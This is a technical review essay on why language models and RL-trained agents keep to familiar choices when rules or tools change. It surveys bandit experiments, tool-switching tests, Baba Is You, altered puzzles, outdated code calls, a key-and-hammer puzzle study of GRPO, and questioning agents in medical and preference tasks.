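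Rigid behaviour can also be harmless while conditions stay the same. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), two options gave rewards equally often, and their odds never changed. In one setting, DeepSeek chose each option 50% of the time on average, and people did roughly the same. But the standard deviation between runs was 45 percentage points for DeepSeek and 18 for people, so in most runs DeepSeek must have chosen one option almost every time. It still received about as much reward as it would have by alternating.

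All three models perseverated for longer on the random schedule but also won more in total. Wang and colleagues take this as further evidence that a model can be rigid and still score well. However, their definition of perseveration may explain part of the result. On the random schedule, planet E can be better, then tie with planet V, then be better again. The previously better planet regains its lead in this way about a quarter of the time, and staying with it is then correct but still counts as perseveration. DeepSeek's average counts also exceed 16 trials, the longest that any set of odds can last, so they must include trials after the odds had changed again. The differences between models are therefore more informative than the differences between schedules.

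### Three possible causes of slow switching

To look for causes, the researchers fitted a rule like Q-learning to the choices. Each planet's value starts at 0 and moves part of the way towards each new result, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. Wins and losses have separate learning rates, which set how far the value moves. The value of the other planet moves towards the opposite result, but its learning rate is multiplied by a fraction κ. The values then determine the choice:

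chance of choosing E = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of E − value of V)))

The larger β is, the more consistently the player picks the planet with the higher value. These are the estimates for the models on the fixed schedule:

| Player | Learning from wins | Learning from losses | β | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.47 | 0.017 | 2.5 | 0.55 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.37 | 0.14 | 4.7 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.26 | 0.083 | 3.3 | 0.88 |
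| People | 0.98 | 0.50 | 1.3 | 0.40 |

DeepSeek barely learned from losses. With these rates, a single loss lowers a planet's value from 1 to about 0 for a person, but only to 0.97 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek would need 41 losses in a row to bring the value below 0.

Gemini learned more from losses but committed more strongly to the planet it preferred. If the planets' values differ by 0.5, Gemini's β gives a 91% chance of choosing the higher-valued planet, compared with 66% for people.

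The third suggested cause is a high κ, as in GPT-5.2 and Gemini. Each win on one planet also lowers the value of the other, even though the model has no new evidence from that other planet. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes the alternative harder to return to. But lowering its value is a sensible inference when one planet is usually good while the other is bad. The same rule also raises the other planet's value after a loss, so a high κ need not slow switching.

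These estimates summarise the choices and do not show how the language models produced them. The fitted rule has no term for simple repetition, which Miller and colleagues consider the basis of habit. If a model tended to repeat the letter that appeared most often in its prompt, this could show up in the fit as weak learning from losses or a high β.

The models' weights did not change during the task. Any preference a model developed for E or V came from at most 250 choices in its context, so the experiment measures perseveration within one session, not the effect of overtraining.

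### Tools that stop working without notice

The same problem can affect an agent whose usual tool breaks. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents three groups of interchangeable tools for scheduling meetings. Only one group worked at a time, and calls to the others returned a bare failure message. After turn 40, Ye continued copies of each run in three ways: the working group stayed the same, changed back to an earlier one, or changed to one that had never worked before. The unchanged copy shows how the agent would have behaved without the change.

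The table shows how often agents completed their task when the group stayed the same and when it changed to one that had never worked before:

| Model | No change | New group works |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% |

Ye also used a stricter score, which multiplies the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. An agent that always calls both the working group and one other has a share of 50%, so after two changes it scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, even though it has completed every task. GPT-5.5 hedged in a similar way and averaged only 0.14, so its low score hid successful adaptation, the reverse of the problem with total wins.

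Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had last worked and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.86, and DeepSeek's rose from 0.38 to 0.74. MiMo's rose only from 0.13 to 0.15, and Gemini's from 0.25 to 0.32. The stronger models could evidently focus on the working tools when told to, so their low scores without the instruction did not reflect a lack of ability. For the weaker models, the cause could be rigidity or difficulty following the instruction. Ye also notes that calling a failed group is perseveration only if the agent had settled on that group, and some agents never settled on any.

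### Walls that no longer block the way

Before those tests began, agents had no reason to prefer one planet or tool group. The puzzle game Baba Is You can contradict expectations that a model learned in training. Its rules are words on the board, such as WALL IS STOP, and players can change the rules by pushing the words. In *Code over Words*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) created levels where the rules match everyday expectations, levels where the rules contradict them (lava is safe, for example) and levels where the rules change during play.

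When choosing moves directly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 58% of the levels with ordinary rules and 13% of those with contradictory ones. Gemini 3 Pro's solve rate fell from 62% to 13%. People who had watched a tutorial video had a smaller drop, from 96% to 82%, which suggests that the contradictory levels may also be somewhat harder for other reasons.

To measure the influence of expectations more directly, Xu and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to two moves that could continue a description, one following the stated rule and the other following everyday experience. Llama-3-70B gave the rule-following move a probability 0.18 lower than the everyday one when the rule was in ordinary words, but 0.29 higher when the rule was written as code. The researchers suggest that code removes some of the associations of words like "wall". Code may also state the rule more precisely.

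In tests with ordinary words, the 70-billion-parameter Llama relied on everyday expectations more than the 8-billion-parameter version did. But larger models don't always adapt worse. In the game itself, Qwen2.5-72B solved 3 of 45 contradictory levels by choosing moves directly, while Qwen2.5-7B solved 1.

Writing code also improved play. Qwen2.5-72B solved 7% of the contradictory levels when it chose moves directly, 20% when it reasoned step by step first, and 53% when it wrote a program to solve the level. But a program can help with planning too, so the improvement may not come only from overcoming expectations.

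The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 600 pairs of examples to write the current rules as code, which a separate search program used to find moves. Each pair showed the same map under opposite rules, such as WALL IS STOP and WALL IS PASS, so the model had to read the rule to write the correct code. The resulting system solved 34 of 45 contradictory levels, compared with 27 after standard fine-tuning. The gap was narrower on levels with ordinary rules, at 42 to 40.

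Supervised fine-tuning can therefore make a model more sensitive to its context if the training examples include pairs of otherwise identical situations that require different responses. Such pairs are easy to generate for a puzzle game, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they could be expensive to collect elsewhere.

### Reasoning back to the familiar solution

Giving a model more time to think does not always help. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered well-known puzzles and maths problems so that the familiar solution was wrong. In one classic puzzle, the solver works out how a pair of rabbits multiplies. In the altered version, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before answering, treated them as temporarily infertile and gave the classic solution.

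The researchers compared reasoning models with base versions that answer without this long reasoning. The table shows how often each gave the right answer to 80 altered puzzles:

| Base and reasoning version | Base | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 68% | 37% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off and on | 65% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 73% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off and on | 66% | 66% |
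| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 54% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 30% | 38% |

The largest drops came from switching on thinking in the same model. The amount of training was the same in both conditions, so it cannot explain these drops, although training may have taught the model to reason in this way. Among models with extra training for reasoning, DeepSeek R1 did slightly worse than its base version and QwQ-32B did better than its own. The puzzle experiments in the next section give a more exact comparison, of one model before and after RL.

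Jang and colleagues prefer a score that counts only attempts in which the model first seemed to understand the altered condition. This separates ignoring a condition from misunderstanding it. QwQ scores 39% on this measure, slightly below its base version's 41%. But another language model classified 98% of QwQ's attempts as showing understanding, compared with 73% of the base version's. The score therefore leaves out many more of the base version's attempts, which may be the ones on harder puzzles.

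To see where the reasoning went wrong, the researchers compared each paragraph of it with solutions to the original and altered problems. In attempts that ended in a wrong answer, the reasoning resembled the original solution more and more as it went on. Limiting Qwen3-32B to 2,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) of thinking raised its accuracy on altered competition problems from 30% to 51%, but lowered it on the unaltered problems from 73% to 29%. Adding a hint worked better because it raised accuracy on the altered problems to 43% without lowering it on the originals.

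Some of these errors may come from a reasonable prior. Models often assumed that an unusual condition was a typo, and people who send a near-copy of a famous problem do sometimes copy it wrongly. But a model also dismissed as a mistake an explicit statement in the prompt that the puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, and the prior does little to justify that. The researchers acknowledge that they did not identify which part of RL, if any, produces the behaviour.

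### Outdated software calls

Software developers regularly change the rules that coding models have learned. In the Python tests by Ashik and colleagues, models often adopted part of a change but still wrote code that failed. Of the answers that adopted at least part of the change, 43% ran when the prompt gave only a short description and 66% ran when it gave full documentation. Asking the models to reason first and then check their code, including for uses of the old function, raised the share to about 74%.

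Changes to an existing function were harder for the models than replacements or new functions. Even when the models had documentation, only 58% of the answers that adopted such a change ran. Ashik and colleagues suggest that models keep using the old arguments because the function itself looks familiar.

Even without overtraining, models may write outdated library calls because those calls are common in the code they learn from. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) notes that training data can mix old and new ways of using the same library. Developers eventually replace only 22% of their uses of outdated functions, according to research cited in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025).

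Putting documentation in the prompt does not change the model's weights, which still encode the old way of calling the function. *CodeUpdateArena* (Liu, Pandit and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark, tested whether training could update the weights instead. It contains 670 programming tasks based on invented changes to 54 Python functions, such as a new option to sort in reverse order. A solution counted only if it passed the tests with the new version of the function and failed at least one with the old version.

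Fine-tuning small code models on documentation of a change did not help them solve the tasks, but putting the same documentation in the prompt did. Fine-tuning on examples of the new function in use worked even better than the prompt. The models apparently needed to practise the new response rather than just train on a description of it.

Researchers still use the benchmark. For example, *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) tests a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on it. But a new sorting option usually leaves the old call working, so a model can learn the option without abandoning the old call. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* addresses the old habit more directly. It selects contexts in which models consistently write an outdated call and trains the models to write the current one instead.

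## A puzzle agent that must decide when a familiar tool has stopped working

When a finished language model keeps following an old rule, nobody knows exactly how strongly its training favoured that rule, or whether RL made the model more or less likely to keep following it. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, avoided both problems by training language models only on a small puzzle world they had built. This let them calculate the best choice at every point in a game and compare each model before and after RL.

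In each game, one to three obstacles, such as a locked chest, block the way out of a room. Two tools, for example a key and a hammer, lie beside each obstacle. The agent can pick up a tool, use it on an obstacle, and leave once it has removed every obstacle. It earns a reward of 1 if it leaves before it runs out of moves, and 0 otherwise.

The key normally opens the chest 80% of the time, and the hammer does nothing to it. In some games the lock has changed, so the key never works and only the hammer does. The agent reads the same word, "nothing", whether the key has jammed or the lock has changed. The hammer is also the usual tool for another obstacle, so it doesn't stand out from the other tools. The world has 39 rules like this one, and the researchers tested the agents on nine of them.

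### How many failures are enough

Suppose the lock has changed in 5% of games. Out of 1,000 games, the key then fails in all 50 with a changed lock. It also fails by bad luck in 190 of the other 950. After one failure, the chance that the lock has changed is therefore 50 / (50 + 190), or 21%. A second failure in a row would happen by bad luck in only 38 games, which raises the chance to 50 / 88, or 57%. After a third it is 87%. In general, after k failures,

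belief that the lock has changed = v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2^k)

where v is the share of games in which the lock has changed. If v is 30%, a single failure raises the belief to 68%.

Now suppose the agent can use a tool only once more. The hammer works if the lock has changed. The key works if the lock has not changed and the key doesn't jam. The hammer is the better choice when

belief > 0.8 × (1 − belief)

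which means a belief above 0.8 / 1.8, or about 0.44. For a lock that changes in 5% of games, the agent should try the key again after one failure and switch after two. At that point the hammer has a 57% chance of working and the key 35%.

An agent with moves to spare could try the key again and still have time for the hammer, so the researchers limited each game in the RL stage to between four and seven moves. Picking up both tools and leaving takes three moves. A limit of six therefore allows three uses of a tool, and an agent that has failed twice has one use left.

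### A prior set by the training data

The researchers wrote all of the models' training data to control what the models expected. Each model trained on 9 million games, written with a vocabulary of 108 words and symbols. In each game, a scripted player tried the usual tool first, and after each failure it switched tools with a probability equal to its estimate of the chance that the rule had changed. After two failures with the key, for example, it chose the hammer 57% of the time.

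This is not the best way to play, since the best player would always choose the hammer at that point. But it means that a model that copies the player perfectly also reproduces the ideal belief in its choices. The researchers measured this with

switch probability = probability of using the hammer / (probability of using the hammer + probability of using the key)

If a model gives the hammer 40%, the key 30% and other actions the rest, its switch probability is 57%.

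The main models had 10.7 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model, and saw each game once. Before RL, they matched the ideal belief closely:

| Situation | Ideal belief | Switch probability before RL | Switch probability after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock changes in 5% of games, one failure | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| Lock changes in 5% of games, two failures | 57% | 56% | 77% |
| Lock changes in 30% of games, one failure | 68% | 67% | 84% |

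### Well-practised rules were not the rigid ones

The researchers also varied how often a rule appeared in the training data, from 900 games to 90,000. The model responded least to failures of the rules it had seen rarely, the opposite of what we would expect if practice alone made a model rigid. Each further failure of those rules raised the switch probability by less than it should have. For the rules the model had seen most, the switch probability was within two percentage points of the ideal belief on average.

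But more practice with a rule also meant more examples of when to abandon it. If the lock changes in 5% of games, it changes in about 4,500 of 90,000 games but only about 45 of 900. The models' experience was therefore closer to the varied practice of the chess masters than to the single routine of Betsch's participants. The result shows that frequent practice need not make a model rigid if the practice includes exceptions, but not what happens when a model practises only the usual response.

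### What RL did to the models' choices

The researchers then trained the models with GRPO on puzzles with one obstacle. As the table shows, the trained models switched less when the key was the better choice and more when the hammer was. For the reliable lock, the difference between how often they switched after one failure and after two grew from 34 percentage points to 67, so RL made the models more sensitive to the evidence. RL could easily have made them more likely to keep trying the key after it failed, because the key usually works and most rewarded attempts therefore use it.

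This change happened because GRPO rewards the choice that wins more often, however uncertain the agent should be. After two failures, for example, an agent that always chooses the hammer wins 57% of the time, while one that chooses it 56% of the time wins about 47%. RL therefore moved the switch probabilities further from the ideal belief, but the models played better. On new puzzles, RL closed between 74% and 95% of the gap in reward between the original model and the best possible player. The models also caught up on rules that had been rare in the training data.

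These figures alone don't prove that the models were following the reward, because in all three rows of the table the model already preferred the better tool before RL. Training that only exaggerated its existing preferences would have moved all three numbers in the same direction. A stronger test is whether RL can teach a model to switch if it almost never did so before.

### When the agent hardly ever tries the hammer

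To create such models, the researchers added a second scripted player to the training data that kept using the usual tool until it had failed four times. They varied how many games this player played, so that after two failures, the players in the data chose the hammer in anywhere from 1 of every 23 decisions to 1 of every 23,000. The lock still changed just as often, so switching after two failures remained the better choice. The models learned to switch about as rarely as the players in their data.

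At the most frequent of these levels, RL taught 21 of 30 models to switch even though they had strongly preferred the key, so it cannot have merely exaggerated their existing preferences. At about 1 in 115, it taught 10 of 30. At 1 in 232 or rarer, it taught none of 90 and made their habit-like behaviour worse, reducing the small probability they had given the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

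This happens because GRPO compares each attempt's reward with its group's average. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a chest with a changed lock and uses only the key. All four attempts earn 0, so none differs from the average and the agent learns nothing from the group. If one attempt uses the hammer and wins a reward of 1, the average is 0.25. That attempt is 0.75 above the average and the others are 0.25 below it, so training makes switching more likely.

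*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out the same problem in maths training, where the questions a model most needs to learn from are the ones on which every attempt fails. In an example from *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), groups of attempts that all failed made up about 90% of all groups at the start of training.

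When a chest's lock is unchanged, an attempt that switches to the hammer fails while others in its group often succeed with the key, so GRPO makes switching less likely. An agent that rarely switches therefore still learns from chests where switching is wrong, but almost never from those where it would be right.

### Counting the groups that succeed

Sanchez-Corcuera's team found that they could predict which RL runs would succeed from the model's behaviour before RL. For each puzzle, they calculated the probability q that a single attempt would switch at the right time and win. The probability that a group of N attempts contains at least one such success is

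1 − (1 − q)^N

Adding this up over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of successful groups. Across 400 runs, about one run in ten learned to switch when this number was 10, about half when it was 35, and about nine in ten when it was 80.

The count explains why larger groups often did worse with the same total number of attempts. Here is an example with 102,400 attempts, the number in a standard run, and locks that change in 5% of games. It assumes that an agent attempting a changed lock has a 2% chance of switching and winning, which is an invented figure.

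| Attempts per group | Groups with a changed lock | Chance that such a group succeeds | Expected successful groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,280 | 8% | 99 |
| 64 | 80 | 73% | 58 |
| 256 | 20 | 99% | 20 |

The expected number of winning switches is 102 in every row, but when groups are large, many of those switches fall in the same group, where a second success adds little. In the experiments at the 1-in-23 level, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch with groups of 4, 3 of 10 with groups of 64, and 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

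More training can make up for a low rate of success. When the researchers showed the models the same 400 puzzles eight times each instead of once, all 10 runs with groups of 256 succeeded, up from 1 in 10. They also gave the models four or eight times as many attempts at the 1-in-232 level, where every run had failed. From the count, they predicted that 15.1 of these 20 runs would learn to switch, and 15 did. For a switch ten times rarer, they estimate that half of the runs would succeed with about 40 times the original number of attempts.

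So longer training could make an agent less rigid here, but stopping too early would leave it slightly more rigid than before RL. The added rigidity did not seem to last, because 21 of 30 unsuccessful runs learned to switch when the researchers continued training them. Nine of 10 runs that started from the original models learned to switch, and the difference between the two rates could be chance.

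Repeating puzzles helped even more than the count predicted. With groups of 4 and the same total number of groups, 6 of 10 runs learned when each puzzle appeared once, and all 10 did when each appeared 32 times. The models also became more likely to switch and win on puzzles outside the training set, so they were not just memorising the answers.

### All nine rules or none

Of the 210 runs in the main experiment on rare switching, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine rules, 53 for all nine, and only 19 for some but not all. In one run, the agent never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during RL, yet its probability of switching for that rule rose by 93 percentage points.

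The successful models had apparently learned something general, such as "if the usual tool fails, try the other one". All 39 rules share this structure, so succeeding with any obstacle in training could strengthen the same response to the others. The researchers did not examine the networks' internals to check this explanation.

A single training run can therefore be misleading. Near the threshold, two runs with similar expected counts can produce one agent that switches for every rule and another that switches for none. Someone who trained only one agent might conclude that RL makes agents flexible or that it makes them inflexible, depending on which agent they got.

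The researchers also changed the learning rate, the version of GRPO and other training details, in 910 runs altogether. The number of successful groups always predicted the result better than the number of successful attempts or different puzzles solved. But the threshold varied. With a lower learning rate, for example, a run needed two to three times as many successful groups.

### Does RL only sharpen what a model already does?

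These results bear on a wider debate about RL for language models. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that RL mostly makes models better at finding solutions they could already find, which researchers call sharpening. They tested for it with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

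In a hypothetical example, a model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%. After RL, it solves the first in 60% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 6% to 30% because it solves the first problem more reliably, but its average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50% because it can no longer solve the second.

Yue's team found this pattern in maths, coding and visual reasoning. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems it had not trained on:

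| GRPO steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Lucky guesses could inflate the scores for 256 attempts, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. For most of those problems, the original model produced at least one valid solution.

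In the last 150 steps, the model's score with one attempt per problem rose by 1.2 points, while its score with 256 attempts fell by 2.7. This result comes closest to showing an effect of overtraining among the evidence here on RL in language models, although the model's single-attempt score was still improving slightly. However, it measures the range of problems a model can solve, not how the model responds when a rule changes. If RL also removes responses that would be useful after a change, the count of successful groups suggests that the agent would find it harder to relearn them, but nobody has tested that link directly.

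Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues argue that whether RL only sharpens what a model can already do depends on how often the model already succeeds with the new action and how much training it gets. Results from Cai and colleagues fit this view. They found that ordinary RL lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points across five models. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above that of the original models when they fine-tuned the models on a few worked solutions to problems at the edge of their ability before applying RL.

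In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small language models two operations on strings of digits, but not how to combine them. Before RL, none of the models solved any of 150 test problems that required combining the operations, even with 64 attempts at each. RL did not help two of the models, but it raised the third, Gemma-3-1B, from 0% to 48% with one attempt per problem. Before RL, Gemma could already solve 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. So a model can score zero on a test and still have enough rare successes in training for RL to improve it.

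The strongest evidence against pure sharpening comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a model from scratch on puzzles that required rewriting strings of symbols. They limited the length of its answers, and the step-by-step solutions to the hardest puzzles were too long to fit. Before RL, the model solved none of the 32 hardest test puzzles in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, it solved such puzzles within 16 attempts by combining several steps into one.

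The hardest puzzles were not in the RL training data, and 60% of that data consisted of puzzles whose full solution did fit. The model must therefore have applied what it learned from easier puzzles to harder ones, much as the key-and-hammer agents learned to switch tools under a rule where they had never tried switching. RL still needed successes to learn from, but they could come from other problems.

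*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) tested sharpening on its own by training language models to give the answers to which they already assigned the highest probability, without checking whether those answers were right. This sometimes helped at first, but performance often collapsed later. Rewarding correct answers improved performance more steadily, with a clearer advantage on hard maths problems. As in the rare-switch experiments, RL with a task reward did more than strengthen the models' existing tendencies.

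### Small models and a first look at a larger one

In the key-and-hammer experiments, the threshold did not detectably change between models with 1.3 million parameters and those with 85 million, the largest size tested. Today's language models are far larger and learn from real text rather than a fixed template. The threshold of 35 also applies only to this puzzle world and training method. The researchers' formula failed to predict the threshold for learning rates or model sizes outside the range they had used to fit it.

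The experiments cover only one kind of conflict, in which an agent's own attempts fail. The agent can learn more by trying a tool again, but it can't inspect the lock or ask whether anyone has replaced it. The results are therefore better evidence of how agents use information than of how they search for it. They also don't explain why post-training sometimes weakens a model's use of evidence and sometimes makes it explore more. Instruction tuning can make models rely less on context, and reasoning models can override explicit instructions, but RL increases exploration in bandit tasks (repeated choices between options with uncertain rewards).

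The researchers also ran a preliminary test on OLMo-3-7B, a larger model with 7 billion parameters trained on ordinary text. They described the puzzles in plain English and told the model that even the right tool fails about 20% of the time. After one failure, the final version of the model switched 95% of the time for rules with weak associations and 74% of the time for rules with strong ones, such as a key and a lock. Unlike in the small models, stronger associations went with less switching. Part of this difference existed before any failure, when the model was already less likely to choose the alternative for strong rules.

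Even the lower figure does not suggest rigidity. If the agent had only one tool use left, switching after a single failure would be better only if the rule changed in more than about 14% of games. The model may have given up on the usual tool too early. The versions released after further training also switched more often after one failure than the original did.

But OLMo-3-7B couldn't play whole games well enough for the researchers to train it with RL. Its final version won only 60% of the games in which the usual tools worked, and nearly all of its losses came from replies that were not valid actions. So the researchers could not use it to test whether the number of successful groups predicts what a large language model will learn.

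## Agents trained by reinforcement to ask questions

The key-and-hammer agents could learn about a lock only by trying tools on it, but an assistant that recommends films or diagnoses patients can ask questions. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that RL often does not teach such agents to ask better questions. As training went on, the agents earned more reward, but their questions became no more informative, and sometimes less so. The researchers call this information self-locking.

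### Film preferences and medical questions

In the preference-estimation task, the agent must estimate how much a user cares about different qualities of films. It sees every film's scores and starts with a guess of 0.5 for each preference. To ask a question, it names two films and a few qualities, and a simple program that simulates the user replies with the preferred film based on those qualities alone. The agent then revises its guess. After at most 10 turns, it earns a reward of 1 if the guess has moved close enough to the true preferences, and 0 otherwise.

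A question counts as informative if each film beats the other on at least one of the named qualities. Suppose film A scores 8 for humour and 3 for action, and film B scores 5 and 7. The answer shows which quality matters more to the user. If film B scored 5 and 2, anyone who cared about either quality would prefer film A, so the agent would learn almost nothing. The researchers measure how well the agent uses the answers by how much closer each revision brings its guess to the user's true preferences.

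In MediQ, the agent reads a short description of a patient and a medical question with four possible answers. It gives each answer a score from 0 to 1, questions a patient played by another language model, and revises the scores after each reply. Here, question quality is the number of new clinical facts a question brings out, and belief updating is the change in the correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer. If the correct answer rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and the highest-scoring wrong answer stays at 0.5, the lead grows by 0.2.

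### Higher scores without better questions

Zou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO, an RL method that compares each outcome with a learned estimate of the expected reward. The share of correct diagnoses on MediQ rose from 39.0% to 50.5%. On the preference task with three qualities per question, the success rate rose from 10.0% to 18.3%.

During training on MediQ and on a version of the preference task with two qualities per question, the agent's belief updating improved only a little, while its questions stopped improving or got worse. After training, only about 5% of its questions were informative in the version with three qualities per question. On MediQ, it uncovered one new fact for every four or five questions.

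To see how much the MediQ agent depended on the patient's replies, the researchers replaced all of them with "Unknown":

| Agent | Score with real replies | Score with every reply "Unknown" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 41.25 | 30.50 | 10.75 |
| After RL | 61.00 | 55.50 | 5.50 |

RL raised the score by about 20 points with real replies and by 25 points without them. The scores behind these gains differ from the 39.0% and 50.5% in the main results, so the exact sizes are somewhat uncertain. The agent seems to have become better at answering from the initial description rather than at learning from the patient. It also stuck to its first judgment more, and a measure of this consistency rose from 78.7 to 92.8.

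The same model scored higher after training that encouraged it to ask better questions and use the answers, so the agent was still missing useful information when it depended less on the replies.

### How the two weaknesses could reinforce each other

The proposed trap starts with an agent that uses answers badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that asking a good question raises the chance of success from 30% to 70% if the agent uses the answer, and has no effect otherwise. An agent that always uses the answer gains 40 percentage points by asking, but one that uses it a tenth of the time gains only 4. In RL, the only reward comes at the end, and detecting a difference one tenth as large takes about 100 times as many conversations, so training does little to encourage the good question.

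An agent that keeps asking poor questions rarely receives an answer worth acting on, so training has few chances to reward it for correctly revising its judgment. Sticking to its first judgment works about as well as changing it. The agent then becomes less likely to use good answers, which makes good questions even less valuable.

Zou and colleagues tested the first half of this explanation by keeping the questions and answers the same but having fixed rules or a stronger language model revise the beliefs. Question quality was then much more closely related to reward. This is good evidence that the agent's poor use of answers had been hiding the value of its questions.

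They also prove limits on how much each ability can improve in one small training step. In simplified form:

gain in question quality ≤ η × α × use of answers

gain in use of answers ≤ η × (β × question quality + γ × use of answers)

Here η is the learning rate, and α, β and γ depend on the task. Question quality is how much the answers would raise an ideal reasoner's confidence in the truth, and use of answers is the sum of the increases in the agent's own confidence. If both are low, neither can improve quickly.

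The proof allows an agent to escape the trap eventually, because the limits rise as the agent's abilities improve. Large values of α, β and γ would let it escape soon. One assumption also contains part of the conclusion: the agent's existing ability to use answers limits how much it can learn from any single answer. The experiments lasted at most 200 training steps, so longer training might have helped, as it did in the key-and-hammer experiments once more groups of attempts had contained a success.

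### Giving credit to individual questions

The proposed remedy, AReW, marks each question as good or bad with a simple check, such as whether the patient's reply contained any information. It adds credit to the good questions in a conversation and subtracts the same total from the bad ones. With one good question, three bad ones and a strength of 0.3, the good question gains 0.3 and each bad one loses 0.1. A good question can therefore get some credit even if the agent later gives the wrong diagnosis. The full version also marks the agent's revisions, for example by whether they moved its guess closer to the truth.

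The table gives the percentage of successful conversations for Qwen2.5-7B. In the troubleshooting task, the agent asks a customer questions to find a fault in a device.

| Task | Before RL | Standard RL | Questions marked | Questions and revisions marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, two qualities per question | 15.0 | 24.0 | 46.0 | 49.3 |
| Preferences, three qualities per question | 10.0 | 18.3 | 32.0 | 80.3 |
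| MediQ | 39.0 | 50.5 | 57.3 | 61.3 |
| Troubleshooting, hard version | 13.3 | 21.3 | 36.0 | 42.3 |

Both versions of AReW beat standard RL on all seven tasks in the main comparison, with both Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, though in one case by only 0.4 points. Marking only the questions also improved belief updating. This supports the second half of the proposed trap, since better questions gave the agent more to learn from.

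The comparison somewhat favours the full version, which uses the correct answer throughout the conversation to mark revisions, while standard RL uses it only to score the end. The share of informative questions on the three-quality task rose from 5% to 83%, but part of that rise is to be expected because AReW trained the agent on almost the same check. When GPT-5 graded the questions separately, their score rose from 0.177 to 0.669 on that task but only from 0.275 to 0.335 on MediQ. The score GPT-5 gave for belief updating on MediQ rose much more, from 0.355 to 0.666, so the MediQ agent may have improved mainly by using the replies better.

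The researchers also reversed some of the marks at random. On the three-quality task, the success rate was 40.0% with a tenth of the marks reversed, 65.0% with a fifth and 30.3% with half. Marks that are wrong half the time contain no information, yet the agent did better than standard RL, which scored 18.3%. Results may therefore vary considerably between runs, and small differences in the table mean little.

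In a more realistic test, the agent helped a simulated customer with phone problems. With standard RL, the agent increasingly told the customer how to make repairs and used its own tools less. This solved some cases, but not those that needed the agent's tools. AReW kept the agent using its tools and raised the average reward after 70 training steps from 0.20 to 0.50.

### Trying buttons with unknown payoffs

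Reinforcement learning does not always discourage exploration. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested this with bandit tasks in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. In one version, a language model chose one of several coloured buttons to press on each of 50 turns. Each button gave a reward that varied randomly around its own fixed average, and the prompt listed earlier presses and their rewards.

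The researchers measured exploration by coverage, the share of buttons that the model had pressed at least once. With ten buttons, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma2 models reached 65% coverage, and the 2-billion-parameter model reached 40%. Coverage stopped growing after about ten presses because the models settled on the best of the buttons they had tried.

When made to press every button first, the 27-billion-parameter model did almost as well as UCB, a standard algorithm that gives a bonus to options it has rarely tried. The model could evidently use the payoffs once it had them, so its main weakness was searching. But it also failed to use some information it already had. When told to calculate UCB's choice before acting, it calculated correctly 87% of the time. In those cases, it followed the calculation only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it still chose the best button among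 those it had already tried.

RL eventually made the smallest model explore more. Coverage was lower after 10,000 training updates than before training, then rose to about 50% by 30,000. An extra reward for pressing an untried button raised it to 70%. RL also made the model less likely to copy whichever button appeared most often in its prompt. When that button was repeated up to ten times, the model chose it 70% of the time before training and 35% after. With many more repetitions, the trained model still tended to copy.

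These results are compatible with those of Zou and colleagues because the tasks give reward differently. Pressing a button immediately gives the agent both information and reward. Asking a question brings no reward by itself, so its value depends on how the agent uses the answer several turns later. The measures also differ, since any untried button adds to coverage but a question counts only if it could reveal something. Because coverage fell early in training, Schmied and colleagues would have reported the opposite result if they had stopped at 10,000 updates.

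An agent that tries more options can still stop exploring too soon. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on bandits with five options. After supervised fine-tuning or RL, the models earned about as much as UCB, even in games six times as long as those in training. But they were more likely than the original models to stop exploring too early and fail badly as a result.

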